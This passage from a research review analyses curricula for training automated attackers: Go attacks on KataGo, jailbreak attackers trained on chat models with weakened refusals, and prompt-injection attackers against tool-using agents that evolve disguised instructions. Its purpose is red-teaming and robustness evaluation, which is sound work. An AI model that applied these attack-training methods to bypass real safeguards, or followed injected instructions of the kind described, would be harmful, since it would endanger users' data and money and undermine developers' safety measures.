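Wang and colleagues then trained the ring attacker further, first against a network from earlier in KataGo's retraining, at 32 to 1,600 visits, and then against the newest one, at 32 to 2,048. After 1,155 more GPU-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. The original attacker had needed only 750 GPU-days to reach a 65% win rate against the unprotected network at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks take more compute but did not stop them.

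The retrained attacker also got worse at its old task, winning only 55.8% of games against the network it had once beaten 97.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues mention that continuing from the earlier protected network gave a better win rate than restarting with the newest one at a single visit. This is the closest they come to testing the choice of stages, but both routes began from the ring attacker and used a curriculum, and the continued run also built on training already done.

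Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds of training themselves. In each round, they trained the target to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new target. They tested the final target against two more attackers that had never practised on the intermediate targets. The table gives the results. The "early attacker" is a copy of the ring attacker from before it discovered rings.

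| Attacker | Target | Started from | Further training (GPU-days) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | early attacker | 1,697 | 91% at 512 visits |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attacker | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring attacker | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Atari | final target of the nine rounds | early attacker | 1,237 | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
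| Stall | final target of the nine rounds | original ring attacker | 211 | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Ninth-round | final target of the nine rounds | eighth-round attacker | 5,114 over all rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |

All of these attackers except the gift attacker capture rings of stones. The gift attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift and continuous attackers to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the continuous attacker's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The big attacker beat the same network after less than 300 GPU-days of further training.

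Over the nine rounds, attackers that could beat their own target could also beat earlier targets, but they usually lost to later ones. With checkpoint 39, by contrast, the weaker network resisted the attack trained against the stronger one. The difference is probably because each round changed the target mainly by blocking a known attack, whereas hundreds of checkpoints of ordinary training changed how KataGo plays in general. Even in the nine rounds, though, training against an earlier target could help an attacker beat a later one only through attacks the later target had yet to block and any general skill the attacker gained.

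None of the attackers in the table trained at more than 1,024 visits, but three of them did well at 65,536 and the other three lost most of their strength well before that. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training compute or the starting point could explain this. Both attackers that began from the early starting point, gift and atari, failed at high search. Perhaps an attacker that starts with a trap that fools deep search is less likely to end up with one that fools only shallow search. The stall attacker doesn't fit this explanation, since it began with the ring attack and still failed, though it also had the least training.

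A longer series of checkpoints did not produce a better attacker. The continuous attacker trained against 17 successive KataGo networks, while the big attacker trained against one network with increasing search. Against the continuous attacker's own target at 65,536 visits, the big attacker won 35% of games and the continuous attacker won 27%. Tseng and colleagues blame the long curriculum, but also think the continuous attacker may by chance have settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

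### Choosing the next stage

The size of the steps mattered too. When the gift attacker moved from 4 visits to 8, its win rate dropped sharply and it learned little, so Tseng and colleagues added stages at 5, 6 and 7. At high search, they usually required a 90% win rate to advance instead of 75%. Games against a slower target took more compute, so they preferred to gather more games against the faster one first, even if each taught the attacker slightly less.

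The fourth of the nine rounds gives the most direct evidence on which weakened target to use. The attacker first practised on a partly retrained copy of the new target, at 128 visits. When it moved to the finished target at 64 visits, it won 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. Tseng and colleagues sent it back to the partly retrained copy for more practice, after which it won 5% against the finished target at 64 visits. They then tried the finished target at only 4 visits and increased its search from there, which worked better. They suspect they could have saved 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days by skipping the partly retrained copy, as they did in later rounds.

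A partly retrained copy has not fully learned the new defence, so the attacker can keep winning with moves that the finished target blocks. At 4 visits, the finished target has the whole defence in its network and only looks less far ahead. The attacker therefore has to get past the defence from its first game, but it can sometimes beat this opponent. The comparison is confounded, however, because the stage that worked also had only a sixteenth as much search as the one that failed.

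## Chat models with part of their refusal training undone

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training, and further training can weaken those refusals. The weakened model has only part of its defence, like the partly retrained Go program. Two projects have trained attackers on such degraded copies. *Auto-RT*, from January 2025, sends every attack to both one degraded copy and the real target. *Jailbreak-R1*, from June 2025, trains its attacker on three degraded copies in turn and leaves the real target out of its main training.

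### Rewarding an attack twice

Auto-RT's attacker uses two language models. One writes a general strategy for rewording requests, and the other applies it to a particular request. Training changes only the first model. Each strategy has to work on many different requests, so the attacker succeeds less often than one that tailors its wording to each request.

The attacker must also keep its strategies varied and preserve the meaning of the original requests. When the target refuses nearly everything, only these two requirements still make the reward differ between attempts. The researchers believe the attacker then learns to satisfy them and drifts away from attacking.

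To make successful attacks more common, one method further trains a copy of the target chat model to refuse less, then sends each attack to both the copy and the original. A judge marks each reply as harmful or safe, and the two marks together determine the attacker's reward.

| Degraded copy | Real target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| safe reply | safe reply | 0 |
| harmful reply | safe reply | 1 |
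| harmful reply | harmful reply | 2 |
| safe reply | harmful reply | 0 |

The last row gives no reward to an attack that works only on the real target, although a red team would want to know about it. Adding up the two successes would give a reward of 1, but the researchers set it to 0 because, in their experiments, an attack that failed on the copy usually failed on the real target too. The reward is therefore based on the assumption that the copy has all of the real target's weaknesses.

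The design does have an advantage over training on a weak target alone. In the exercise example, training on a weak target alone rewards a firm order and a subtler paragraph equally. With Auto-RT's reward, the firm order earns 1 and the subtler paragraph earns 2 if it also works on the strong assistant. This helps only once the attacker has written a subtler paragraph, but the first one that works on the strong assistant already earns the higher reward.

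### When extra reward is safe

Reward shaping means adding reward for partial progress, and it can easily backfire. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. If the agent also gets a reward for keeping its balance, it may do best by riding in circles, since turning towards the goal risks a fall.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the situation seems to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

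F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate, a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1 and suppose that the agent moves through situations with potentials 0, 3 and 7, then turns back to the one with 3. It gains 3, gains 4 and loses 4. Riding in a circle earns nothing overall, because the agent pays back on the way down whatever it gained on the way up.

Over a whole attempt, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only those at the start and the end. If the potential at the end is always zero, attempts from the same starting point get the same total extra reward whatever the agent did, so the extra reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task.

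*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another way to see why the method is safe. Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The paper proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimate of every action in situation s. Since every action gets the same addition, none gains an advantage over the others.

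Auto-RT acknowledges that its extra reward is not potential-based. Each attempt ends once the attacker has written a strategy and the judge has scored the replies, so a potential-based bonus would add the same total to every strategy. The bonus from the degraded copy has to depend on the strategy, because its purpose is to separate promising strategies from hopeless ones when all of them fail on the real target.

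The drawback is that the attacker can earn more with a worse strategy. Suppose one strategy beats the degraded copy on 90% of requests and the real target on none, while another beats both models on the same 40%. The first earns 0.9 per request on average and the second earns 0.8 (0.4 from each model), so training favours a strategy that never works on the real target. If the copy were less degraded and the first strategy beat it on only 30% of requests, that strategy would earn only 0.3, and training would favour the second. The result of training can therefore depend on how much the researchers degrade the copy.

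### Choosing how far to degrade the copy

Auto-RT makes a series of copies of a chat model, each more degraded than the last, and tries the same attacks on all of them. An attack that works on one copy should normally also work on every more degraded one. The paper looks for attacks that work on one model in the series but fail on a more degraded one. The first model in the series on which such an attack works is the attack's first inverse. A model's first inverse rate is the share of attacks for which it is the first inverse.

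Take a real target and three copies, with copy 3 the most degraded. In the table, 1 means that the attack worked.

| Attack | Real target | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | First inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | copy 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | copy 2 |

Attacks A and B follow the expected order. Attack C works on copy 1 but fails on the weaker copies, and attack D works on copy 2 but fails on copy 3. Suppose 3 of 100 attacks behave like C, 20 behave like D, and the rest follow the expected order. The first inverse rate is then 3% for copy 1 and 20% for copy 2. The researchers' rule is to use the last copy before the rate rises sharply, which here is copy 1.

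A more degraded copy might resist an attack because the extra training has damaged more than its refusals. The researchers think a sudden rise in the rate marks the point where training has seriously disrupted the model's ability to write. Such a copy may fail to give a harmful answer because it writes too poorly, much as checkpoint 39 in Go resisted some attacks because it lacked skill.

The tests covered six target models, with six degraded copies of each. The attacker did best against the real target when it trained against the copy that the rule selects. Weaker copies were easier to beat, but training against them did not make the attacker any more successful against the real target, so choosing the copy that gave the most reward would have been a mistake.

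The rule takes little compute to apply because it requires only a set of existing attacks, not a trained attacker. But it doesn't define how large a rise counts as sharp, so someone has to judge that from a chart. It also compares the copies mostly with one another, because the real target can be a first inverse only if an attack works on it, and in a cold start almost none do. A low rate therefore doesn't rule out weaknesses in the real target that the chosen copy lacks.

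### What the degraded copy added

The main experiments used 16 openly available chat models and HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attacker trained on half of the requests, and the researchers tested it on the other half. They scored each method by the average success rate of its 100 best strategies, chosen by their success on the test requests. The attacker could sample up to 9,000 strategies, so a typical strategy would succeed less often than the reported average.

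Auto-RT's second new component checks each attempt before the target sees it. If the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the rewording has changed the meaning of the request, the attempt ends with a penalty. The researchers tried each component separately and compared the results with those of plain reinforcement learning against the real target. The table shows success rates in percent.

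| Target | Plain reinforcement learning | With early check | With degraded copy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 8.20 | 13.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.15 | 7.38 | 25.30 | 48.15 |
| R2D2 | 8.60 | 9.07 | 9.80 | 12.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.55 | 15.00 | 14.60 | 15.00 |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.80 | 22.92 | 35.20 | 55.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.85 | 44.80 | 44.70 | 44.80 |
| Average of all 16 | 21.8 | 24.7 | 29.2 | 38.4 |

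The two runs differ in whether the degraded copy contributes to the reward, so comparing them measures the benefit of a weakened target. The copy helped on 15 of the 16 models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Llama 2 7B came closest to a cold start. Sending it the harmful requests unchanged succeeded 0.45% of the time, and plain reinforcement learning raised this to only 0.50%. With the degraded copy, the success rate was 8.20%.

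The two components together added 16.6 points, well over the 10.3-point sum of their separate gains. The diversity of the attacker's strategies may be part of the reason. With the degraded copy alone, the strategies became more similar on 11 of the 16 models, a possible sign of mode collapse. Adding the early check, which penalises repetition, made them more varied again on 15 of the 16.

On Llama 3 8B, the degraded copy made practically no difference, and all four versions of the method finished within half a point of one another. This is probably because general rewording strategies written by a small model could not do much better than 15%, and a degraded copy doesn't change what kind of attack the attacker can write. Higher success rates are possible on this model. Jailbreak-R1's attacker later succeeded on 58.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B, although with a different judge and with wording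 tailored to each request.

R2D2 is a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers hardened through adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Against R2D2, simple sampling scored 27.18%, while the full Auto-RT method scored 12.45%. Sampling gives a language model four example strategies and has it write more, without any training. Fine-tuning a model on the successful samples also did better than Auto-RT, at 24.24%.

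The researchers take this as evidence of R2D2's strong defences. But strong defences should hurt sampling too, and here they hurt the trained attackers more. Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the attacker to strategies that R2D2 blocks. The researchers also ran a second round of attacks after defending each model against the strategies from the first. Auto-RT's success rate on R2D2 rose from 12.45% to 41.78%, so the first round had evidently missed many effective attacks, and a tester who saw only that round would have overestimated R2D2's robustness.

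The researchers also tried weakening a target through examples in its input, which testers can do without access to the model's weights. On two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the full method succeeded about 15% and 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for plain reinforcement learning on each. They didn't test the degraded copy separately here, so some of this gain could come from the early check.

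### Three copies, weakest first

Jailbreak-R1's attacker tailors its wording to each request and is trained in three phases. It first learns to imitate about 2,000 existing attacks, then to write varied attacks that stay on topic, without a target. It attacks the degraded copies only in the last phase, where it learns by comparison within groups of six attempts.

In this last phase, a failed attack earns 0. A successful one earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the other attempts in its group. Because of the bonus, rewards still differ when all six attempts in a group succeed, so the attacker still learns to vary its attacks. If all six fail, none gets the bonus and every reward is 0.

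The researchers split their 5,000 training requests equally among the three copies, so the attacker moved to the next copy after a fixed number of requests, whether or not it had mastered the current one. The Go attackers instead moved to a harder opponent once they won often enough.

All three copies are degraded, including the last and strongest. The attacker is not trained against the undegraded model in this phase. That model is used only in a comparison run and possibly in an optional stage of targeted training after the main experiments. The main results therefore measure direct transfer from the degraded copies to the undegraded model.

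The researchers don't say which model they degraded. They tested the attacker on eight models from several companies, so it had not trained against even a weakened version of most of them.

### How well the attacks carried over

The attacker's average success rate over the eight models was 65.19%. The best of the other methods, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, averaged 52.31%. Success rates varied widely between targets.

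| Target | Jailbreak-R1 | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0 | 25.0 |

The attacks clearly worked beyond the degraded copies, since an attacker that had learned only to exploit damaged refusals would not have succeeded on 62% of requests to GPT-4o. But training on the degraded copies may not explain most of Jailbreak-R1's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo. A second version of the attacker skipped the imitation phase and averaged 55.87%, so imitating existing attacks accounts for about nine of the thirteen points in that lead.

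The comparison with other methods has another weakness. The researchers took both the test requests and some of the training requests from HarmBench, so the attacker may have practised on some of the test requests. This could inflate its lead over the other methods, though it would not explain why the attacks worked on models the attacker had never seen.

### What the reward curves leave open

To check whether the curriculum was necessary, the researchers took the attacker from before the last phase and trained it directly on the undegraded model. Its reward was sparse and did not rise steadily, whereas it rose steadily when training used the three degraded copies. For this comparison, they report only reward curves from training and give no final success rate for the directly trained attacker.

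The curves show that the degraded copies provide a steadier reward signal, but not that the attacker learned more about beating the real target. Reward comes more easily from a weaker model, so the curriculum's curve could be higher even if both attackers were equally good. The directly trained attacker did get some reward, and a few successes can be enough to learn from. To settle the question, the researchers would have had to test both attackers on the undegraded model after the same amount of training.

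It is also unclear whether three copies were better than one, or whether their order mattered. The researchers could have tested these questions by spending all 5,000 requests on a single copy, or by mixing the three copies from the start. On ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, including easier problems often helped more than putting them first.

The optional targeted training started from the finished attacker. After a limited amount of training on Llama 2 7B, the attacker's success rate on that model rose by 3.8%. Its success rate also rose on Qwen 2.5 7B and Vicuna 7B but fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. Training against one model can thus make the attacker worse against another, even one from the same company. A cold start can't explain the small gain, because an attacker that already succeeds on 65.5% of requests has plenty of successes to learn from. The researchers may have stopped training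 too early.

### Working back to the original model

An earlier project, *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025), did compare working through degraded copies with attacking the real target directly, but it searched for a separate attack for each request instead of training an attacker. The researchers began with a heavily degraded copy, used the resulting attack to start a search on a less degraded one, and continued until they reached the original model. As a control, they ran the same search directly on the original for the same number of steps.

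Using the degraded copies raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from well under half of requests to nearly all, and on Llama 3 from just under half to about three quarters. On two less protected models, the direct search already succeeded almost every time, so using the copies brought no improvement.

The method relies on neighbouring copies being so similar that an attack that works on one almost works on the next. The exact amount of damage seems to have mattered less than in Auto-RT. Searches that started from a less degraded copy still made more progress than a standard search without copies. This may be because the search always returns to the original model, where an attack that works only on damaged refusals gets no credit. Auto-RT's attacker can keep collecting reward for such an attack throughout training.

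These results strengthen the case that degraded copies can lead to attacks on the full-strength model. But only one particular attack on one particular request passed from copy to copy. A trained attacker has to carry over a more general skill and apply it to new requests, and Auto-RT's ablation is still the better evidence that this can happen.

### Old targets and later methods

*Auto-RT* appeared at a conference in 2026, but its target models date from 2023 and 2024. Those in Jailbreak-R1 date from 2023 to early 2025. All are several generations old, and developers have since put much more work into making models resist attacks. The strongest target in either study was probably Claude 3.5, against which Jailbreak-R1 had its lowest success rate.

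Later research seems to have moved to other kinds of weakened target. *Climbing the Hill* uses a curriculum of separate models, each more robust than the last. OpenAI could have degraded its own models, but instead trained GPT-Red against a collection of past defenders.

Attackers trained on degraded copies may still be useful as a starting point. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes a method that keeps training an attacker on each request during the attack. This extra training made one of its starting attackers, JB-R1 (presumably the one from Jailbreak-R1), more successful. Similarly, in Go and prompt injection, an attacker that had practised on weaker opponents improved once it could train on the real one. The JB-R1 result is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because JB-R1 had also learned from imitation, which alone might have given it enough early successes to keep learning.

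## Prompt injection through a series of stronger models

Testers who can't alter a model's weights can still let an attacker practise on other models that are easier to beat. Researchers have studied this most directly with prompt injection against AI agents, language models that use tools such as email, online banking or a code repository. An agent that follows an instruction planted in something it reads may leak a password or move money while its user thinks it is summarising a document.

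An attack on a chat model can succeed with any of many harmful answers to the same request, but a prompt injection usually has to make an agent use one particular tool with exactly the right details, such as the attacker's account number. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that making the agent more compliant is therefore not enough, because the attack earns no reward if the agent obeys but gets one detail wrong.

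The experiments use simulated tasks from three benchmarks. InjecAgent tests a single decision and gives the agent only two tools, the one its user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in settings such as banking and office work, gives the agent every tool in the setting, and checks whether the attacker's action took place. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 longer tasks in which the agent must adjust its plan. Some text in these tasks contains legitimate instructions that help with the user's request, so the agent can't stay safe by ignoring every instruction it finds.

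### Practising on two models at once

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained attackers on 310 InjecAgent cases. An attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, an open model without a special defence. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the same model with extra training to ignore planted instructions, the attacker's reward stayed near zero.

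Training on Llama first and then on GPT-4o, a harder model, did not work either. The attacker beat Llama in all 100 test cases and GPT-4o in none, and its reward stayed near zero when training continued on GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues blame overfitting to the easier model. They also noticed that partway through training on Llama, the attacker sometimes found attacks that also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Stopping the Llama stage at a different point might have made it more useful.

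Throughout training, RL-Hammer sends every attack to both an easy target model and a robust one. The reward depends on which of them the attack succeeds against.

| Easy target | Robust target | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| attack fails | attack fails | 0 |
| attack succeeds | attack fails | 1 − α |
| attack fails | attack succeeds | α |
| attack succeeds | attack succeeds | 1 |

The researchers choose α between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, the reward is the share of targets beaten. Unlike Auto-RT's reward, this one gives some credit for an attack that works only on the real target. RL-Hammer also drops GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty preserves a model's general abilities, which an attacker doesn't need.

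After training on Llama and GPT-4o together, the attacker succeeded in 98% of test cases against GPT-4o. Another attacker reached 72% against GPT-5, but its training also included GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that was easier to beat. On AgentDojo, which was harder, the success rate against GPT-4o was 51%. An attacker could not expect much more than that, because GPT-4o completed the attacker's task only 63% of the time even when the user asked for it.

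Wen and colleagues also trained RL-Hammer to get harmful answers from chat models, and compared it with Jailbreak-R1, the attacker trained on degraded copies. RL-Hammer succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-4o with one attempt each, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 47% with up to ten. The comparison favours RL-Hammer if it was trained on the model it was attacking, as in the other experiments. Still, training on the real target seems to give an attacker a large advantage over relying on direct transfer.

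### Learning more from rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, returned to training against the real target alone. They argued that a second target makes training more expensive and may send mismatched signals, and that the difficulty of a target "cannot be easily adjusted during training". Their method, PISmith, makes two changes to GRPO:

- It adds a bonus for varied output when few attacks succeed, to prevent mode collapse. The bonus shrinks as the average reward rises towards 0.5. It also switches off whenever the output is already varied enough, because the attacker would otherwise drift into gibberish.
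- It multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by up to five when successes are rare.

For an average reward r̄ below 0.5, the multiplier is

1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5

If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, r̄ is 0.125 and the multiplier is 4, so that attack's advantage rises from about 2.65 to about 10.6. If none succeed, the multiplier reaches 5, but there is no successful attack to apply it to.

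Yin, Geng and colleagues trained attackers on 100 question-answering examples and tested the attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Training method | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5 | 13 |
| RL-Hammer | 48 | 70 |
| PISmith | 87 | 100 |

Without the bonus for variety, PISmith's ASR@1 fell to 9%, and without the multiplier it fell to 57%. PISmith used about half as many training queries as RL-Hammer, 15,000 compared with 30,000, because it sent each attack to one model instead of two. On InjecAgent, PISmith reached an ASR@1 of 95% against GPT-5-nano, a small model on which plain GRPO reached 11%.

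Chen and colleagues tried to get a training signal from failed attacks as well. In their method, AutoInject, a separate language model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. This estimate counts towards the reward, so attacks can receive different rewards even when they all fail.

The comparison helped most against the harder target. On banking tasks, removing it cut the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano. Even without the comparison, the attacker had some successes against GPT-5-nano to learn from. In a complete cold start, it would learn only from the comparison model's judgments about the target, with no successes to test them against.

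### Choosing a model that the attacker sometimes beats

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable model that costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained attackers with PISmith and RL-Hammer against Luna and Terra, then tested them on AgentDyn's 560 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. Neither method succeeded against either model in ten attempts at each combination.

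The test was somewhat unfair to RL-Hammer because its easy target was Llama 3.1 8B in both runs, whereas Wen and colleagues had added GPT-5-mini when they attacked GPT-5. The zeros are therefore evidence only against joint training with a very weak model. Yin and colleagues didn't try AutoInject on these targets.

Chenlong Yin led both projects, and the second one adjusts the difficulty of the target after all, by changing which model the attacker trains on. Every stage uses PISmith, the same training tasks and the same instructions to the attacker, which starts out as a language model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers choose the targets as follows:

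1. Freeze the attacker so that it stops learning, and run it against the final target on the training tasks.
2. If any attempt succeeds, train on the final target next.
3. Otherwise, test the frozen attacker on the other available models and train on the most robust one that it sometimes beats.
4. After training on that model, return to step 1. If the attacker can't beat any of the available models, the procedure ends in failure.

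This check measures the attacker's success against the next target, whereas the Go attackers moved on based on their win rate against the current one. Success against the next target is a better guide to whether the next stage can work, because an attacker may have mastered its current target and still have no success against the next.

The check also takes far fewer queries than training. Ten attempts at each of 180 training tasks take 1,800 queries. Training on the same tasks with the settings of the original PISmith experiments (15 attempts per task in each of ten passes through the data) would take 27,000.

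The cut-off is crude, however. In theory, Yin and colleagues require a minimum chance that a group of attempts is informative, but in practice they accept any success rate above zero. An attacker with one success in 1,800 attempts would pass, although it might learn very slowly. The procedure also requires ranking the candidates by robustness, but Yin and colleagues don't specify how to do this.

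### Stages that worked and stages that failed

Yin and colleagues trained every attacker on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and tested it on the whole benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Final target | Models used in training | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Luna | Llama 3.1 8B and Luna together | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4 | 1.4 |
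| Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3 | 87.5 |
| Terra | Terra only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Terra | Llama 3.1 8B and Terra together | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3 | 45.0 |

The two curricula for Luna differed only in the first model. The attacker that started with GPT-4o-mini learned to beat that model often, but after the full curriculum it succeeded in only 8 of the 560 cases. The attacker that started with GPT-5-nano succeeded in 490.

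According to Yin and colleagues, Luna then blocked nearly all of this attacker's attempts, so the attacker got almost no reward in the second stage. They write GPT-5-nano here but presumably mean GPT-4o-mini, because the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano went on to reach 87.5%. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how often each attacker beat Luna before training on it, which they don't report.

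They did make this measurement for Terra. The attacker with no successes in 1,800 attempts had trained only on GPT-5-nano, and the one that started from an ASR@10 of 6.1% had also trained on Luna. The procedure predicted both outcomes correctly, but two cases are little evidence for a general rule.

The overall scores include the GitHub tasks that the attackers had trained on. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark study, lists AgentDyn's cases as 180 from GitHub, 180 from shopping and 200 from daily life. Without the GitHub cases, the best ASR@10 in the table falls from 87.5% to 85.0% against Luna and from 45.0% to 38.7% against Terra. Most of the success therefore did not come from memorising particular tasks.

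Training on Terra also made the attacker slightly better against Luna, raising its ASR@10 from 87.5% to 93.8%. Some of the Go attackers, by contrast, had got worse against earlier targets. The improvement may have come from Luna being a weaker relative of Terra that seems to have few defences Terra lacks, though the extra training might also have helped.

### How the attacks changed

For one GitHub task, Yin and colleagues show what the attacker wrote after each kind of training. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini openly cancelled the user's request and ordered the agent to do something else. This works on a weak model, but stronger models have learned to reject text that contradicts the user.

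The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's request and presented its own task as something the agent had to do first, but it still used warnings and pressure. After training on Luna, it dropped most of the pressure. After training on Terra, its text was the calmest and shortest, and an agent that followed it would seem to be helping its user.

The calmer attacks might have worked on GPT-4o-mini too, but open contradiction, like the firm order in the exercise example, earned full reward against it. GPT-5-nano seems to have been robust enough to make the attacker stop using open contradiction, but weak enough for the attacker to find an alternative. However, this explanation is based on a single task, and Yin and colleagues don't count how often each attacker used each approach.

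The attacker's instructions may have contributed to the cold start. They were to override the agent's current task and sound authoritative and urgent, which is roughly the approach that stronger models reject. In the question-answering experiments with PISmith, the instructions were instead to present the attacker's task as a new step towards completing the user's request. The curriculum led the attacker to much the same idea without this advice.

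A useful control would have been to give an untrained attacker that advice and test it against Luna. If the attacker had succeeded even occasionally, ordinary training on Luna might have worked from the beginning. The advice would probably not have been enough to beat Terra, since the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano already used this approach and failed 1,800 times.

### Success against other models

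The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra also worked on models outside its curriculum. Yin and colleagues tested it on six of them and on GPT-5.6-Sol without further training. The table shows its ASR@10 in percent on all AgentDyn cases and on the 380 cases outside GitHub.

| Model | All cases | Outside GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 87.1 | 90.5 |
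| GPT-6-Luna | 47.3 | 31.8 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.3 | 2.9 |

SecOPD is a training method meant to make a model resist attackers that adapt to its defences. The attacker here still had a high success rate against SecOPD, despite never having trained against it.

Before any training, the attacker succeeded in one case against Muse-Spark-1.2 and in none against the other five models outside the GPT-5.6 family. Its later success therefore came from the curriculum, but it's unclear which stages were responsible because Yin and colleagues didn't test the attackers from earlier stages on these models. Perhaps training on GPT-5-nano alone would have been enough to beat DeepSeek-v4-flash.

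The attacker succeeded much less often outside the GitHub tasks against GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-flash. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded in 80% of GitHub cases but only 15% of shopping cases. A tester who used the attacker on a new model without further training could therefore find many weaknesses in one kind of task and miss those in another.

AgentDojo provided a test with different tasks. On it, the attacker that finished training on Luna reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% against Luna, and the one that finished on Terra reached 29.9% against Terra. Both rates are about 15 percentage points lower than on AgentDyn, but the untrained attacker never succeeded against either model. The results against Terra ranged from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks. AgentDyn and AgentDojo are similar in design, so good results on both don't guarantee success against agents in everyday use.

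The attacker could also serve as a starting point for more training. Training it further on Muse-Spark-1.2 produced the attacker that carried over to Muse-Spark-1.3. This raised its ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3% on Muse-Spark-1.2 and from 22.0% to 73.9% on Muse-Spark-1.3. Yin and colleagues didn't train a fresh attacker on Muse-Spark-1.2 for comparison, but it would have started with almost no successes.

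Training on Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, was too expensive. The attacker's success rate against Sol was 7.3% overall and 16.7% on GitHub tasks. The Terra stage had begun at 6.1% on GitHub tasks, so the attacker was better prepared for Sol than its predecessor had been for Terra, and a further stage would probably have worked.

### Robustness, family and extra training

All these targets are separate models. Luna is not Terra with part of its defence removed, and GPT-5-nano comes from an earlier generation than either. The results therefore don't show whether degraded copies of Terra would have prepared an attacker better or worse than Luna did.

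One comparison in RL-Hammer is closer to training on a degraded copy, because Meta-SecAlign-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with a defence added. The table shows the success rates, in percent over 100 InjecAgent cases, of attackers trained on one set of models and tested on others. Every attacker trained on Llama, and all but the first also trained on the model named in its row.

| Also trained on | SecAlign-8B | SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 |
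|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other model | 43 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SecAlign-8B | 98 | 99 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 70 | 98 | 7 | 1 | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26 | 30 | 5 | 92 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 17 | 63 | 5 | 0 | 92 | 10 |
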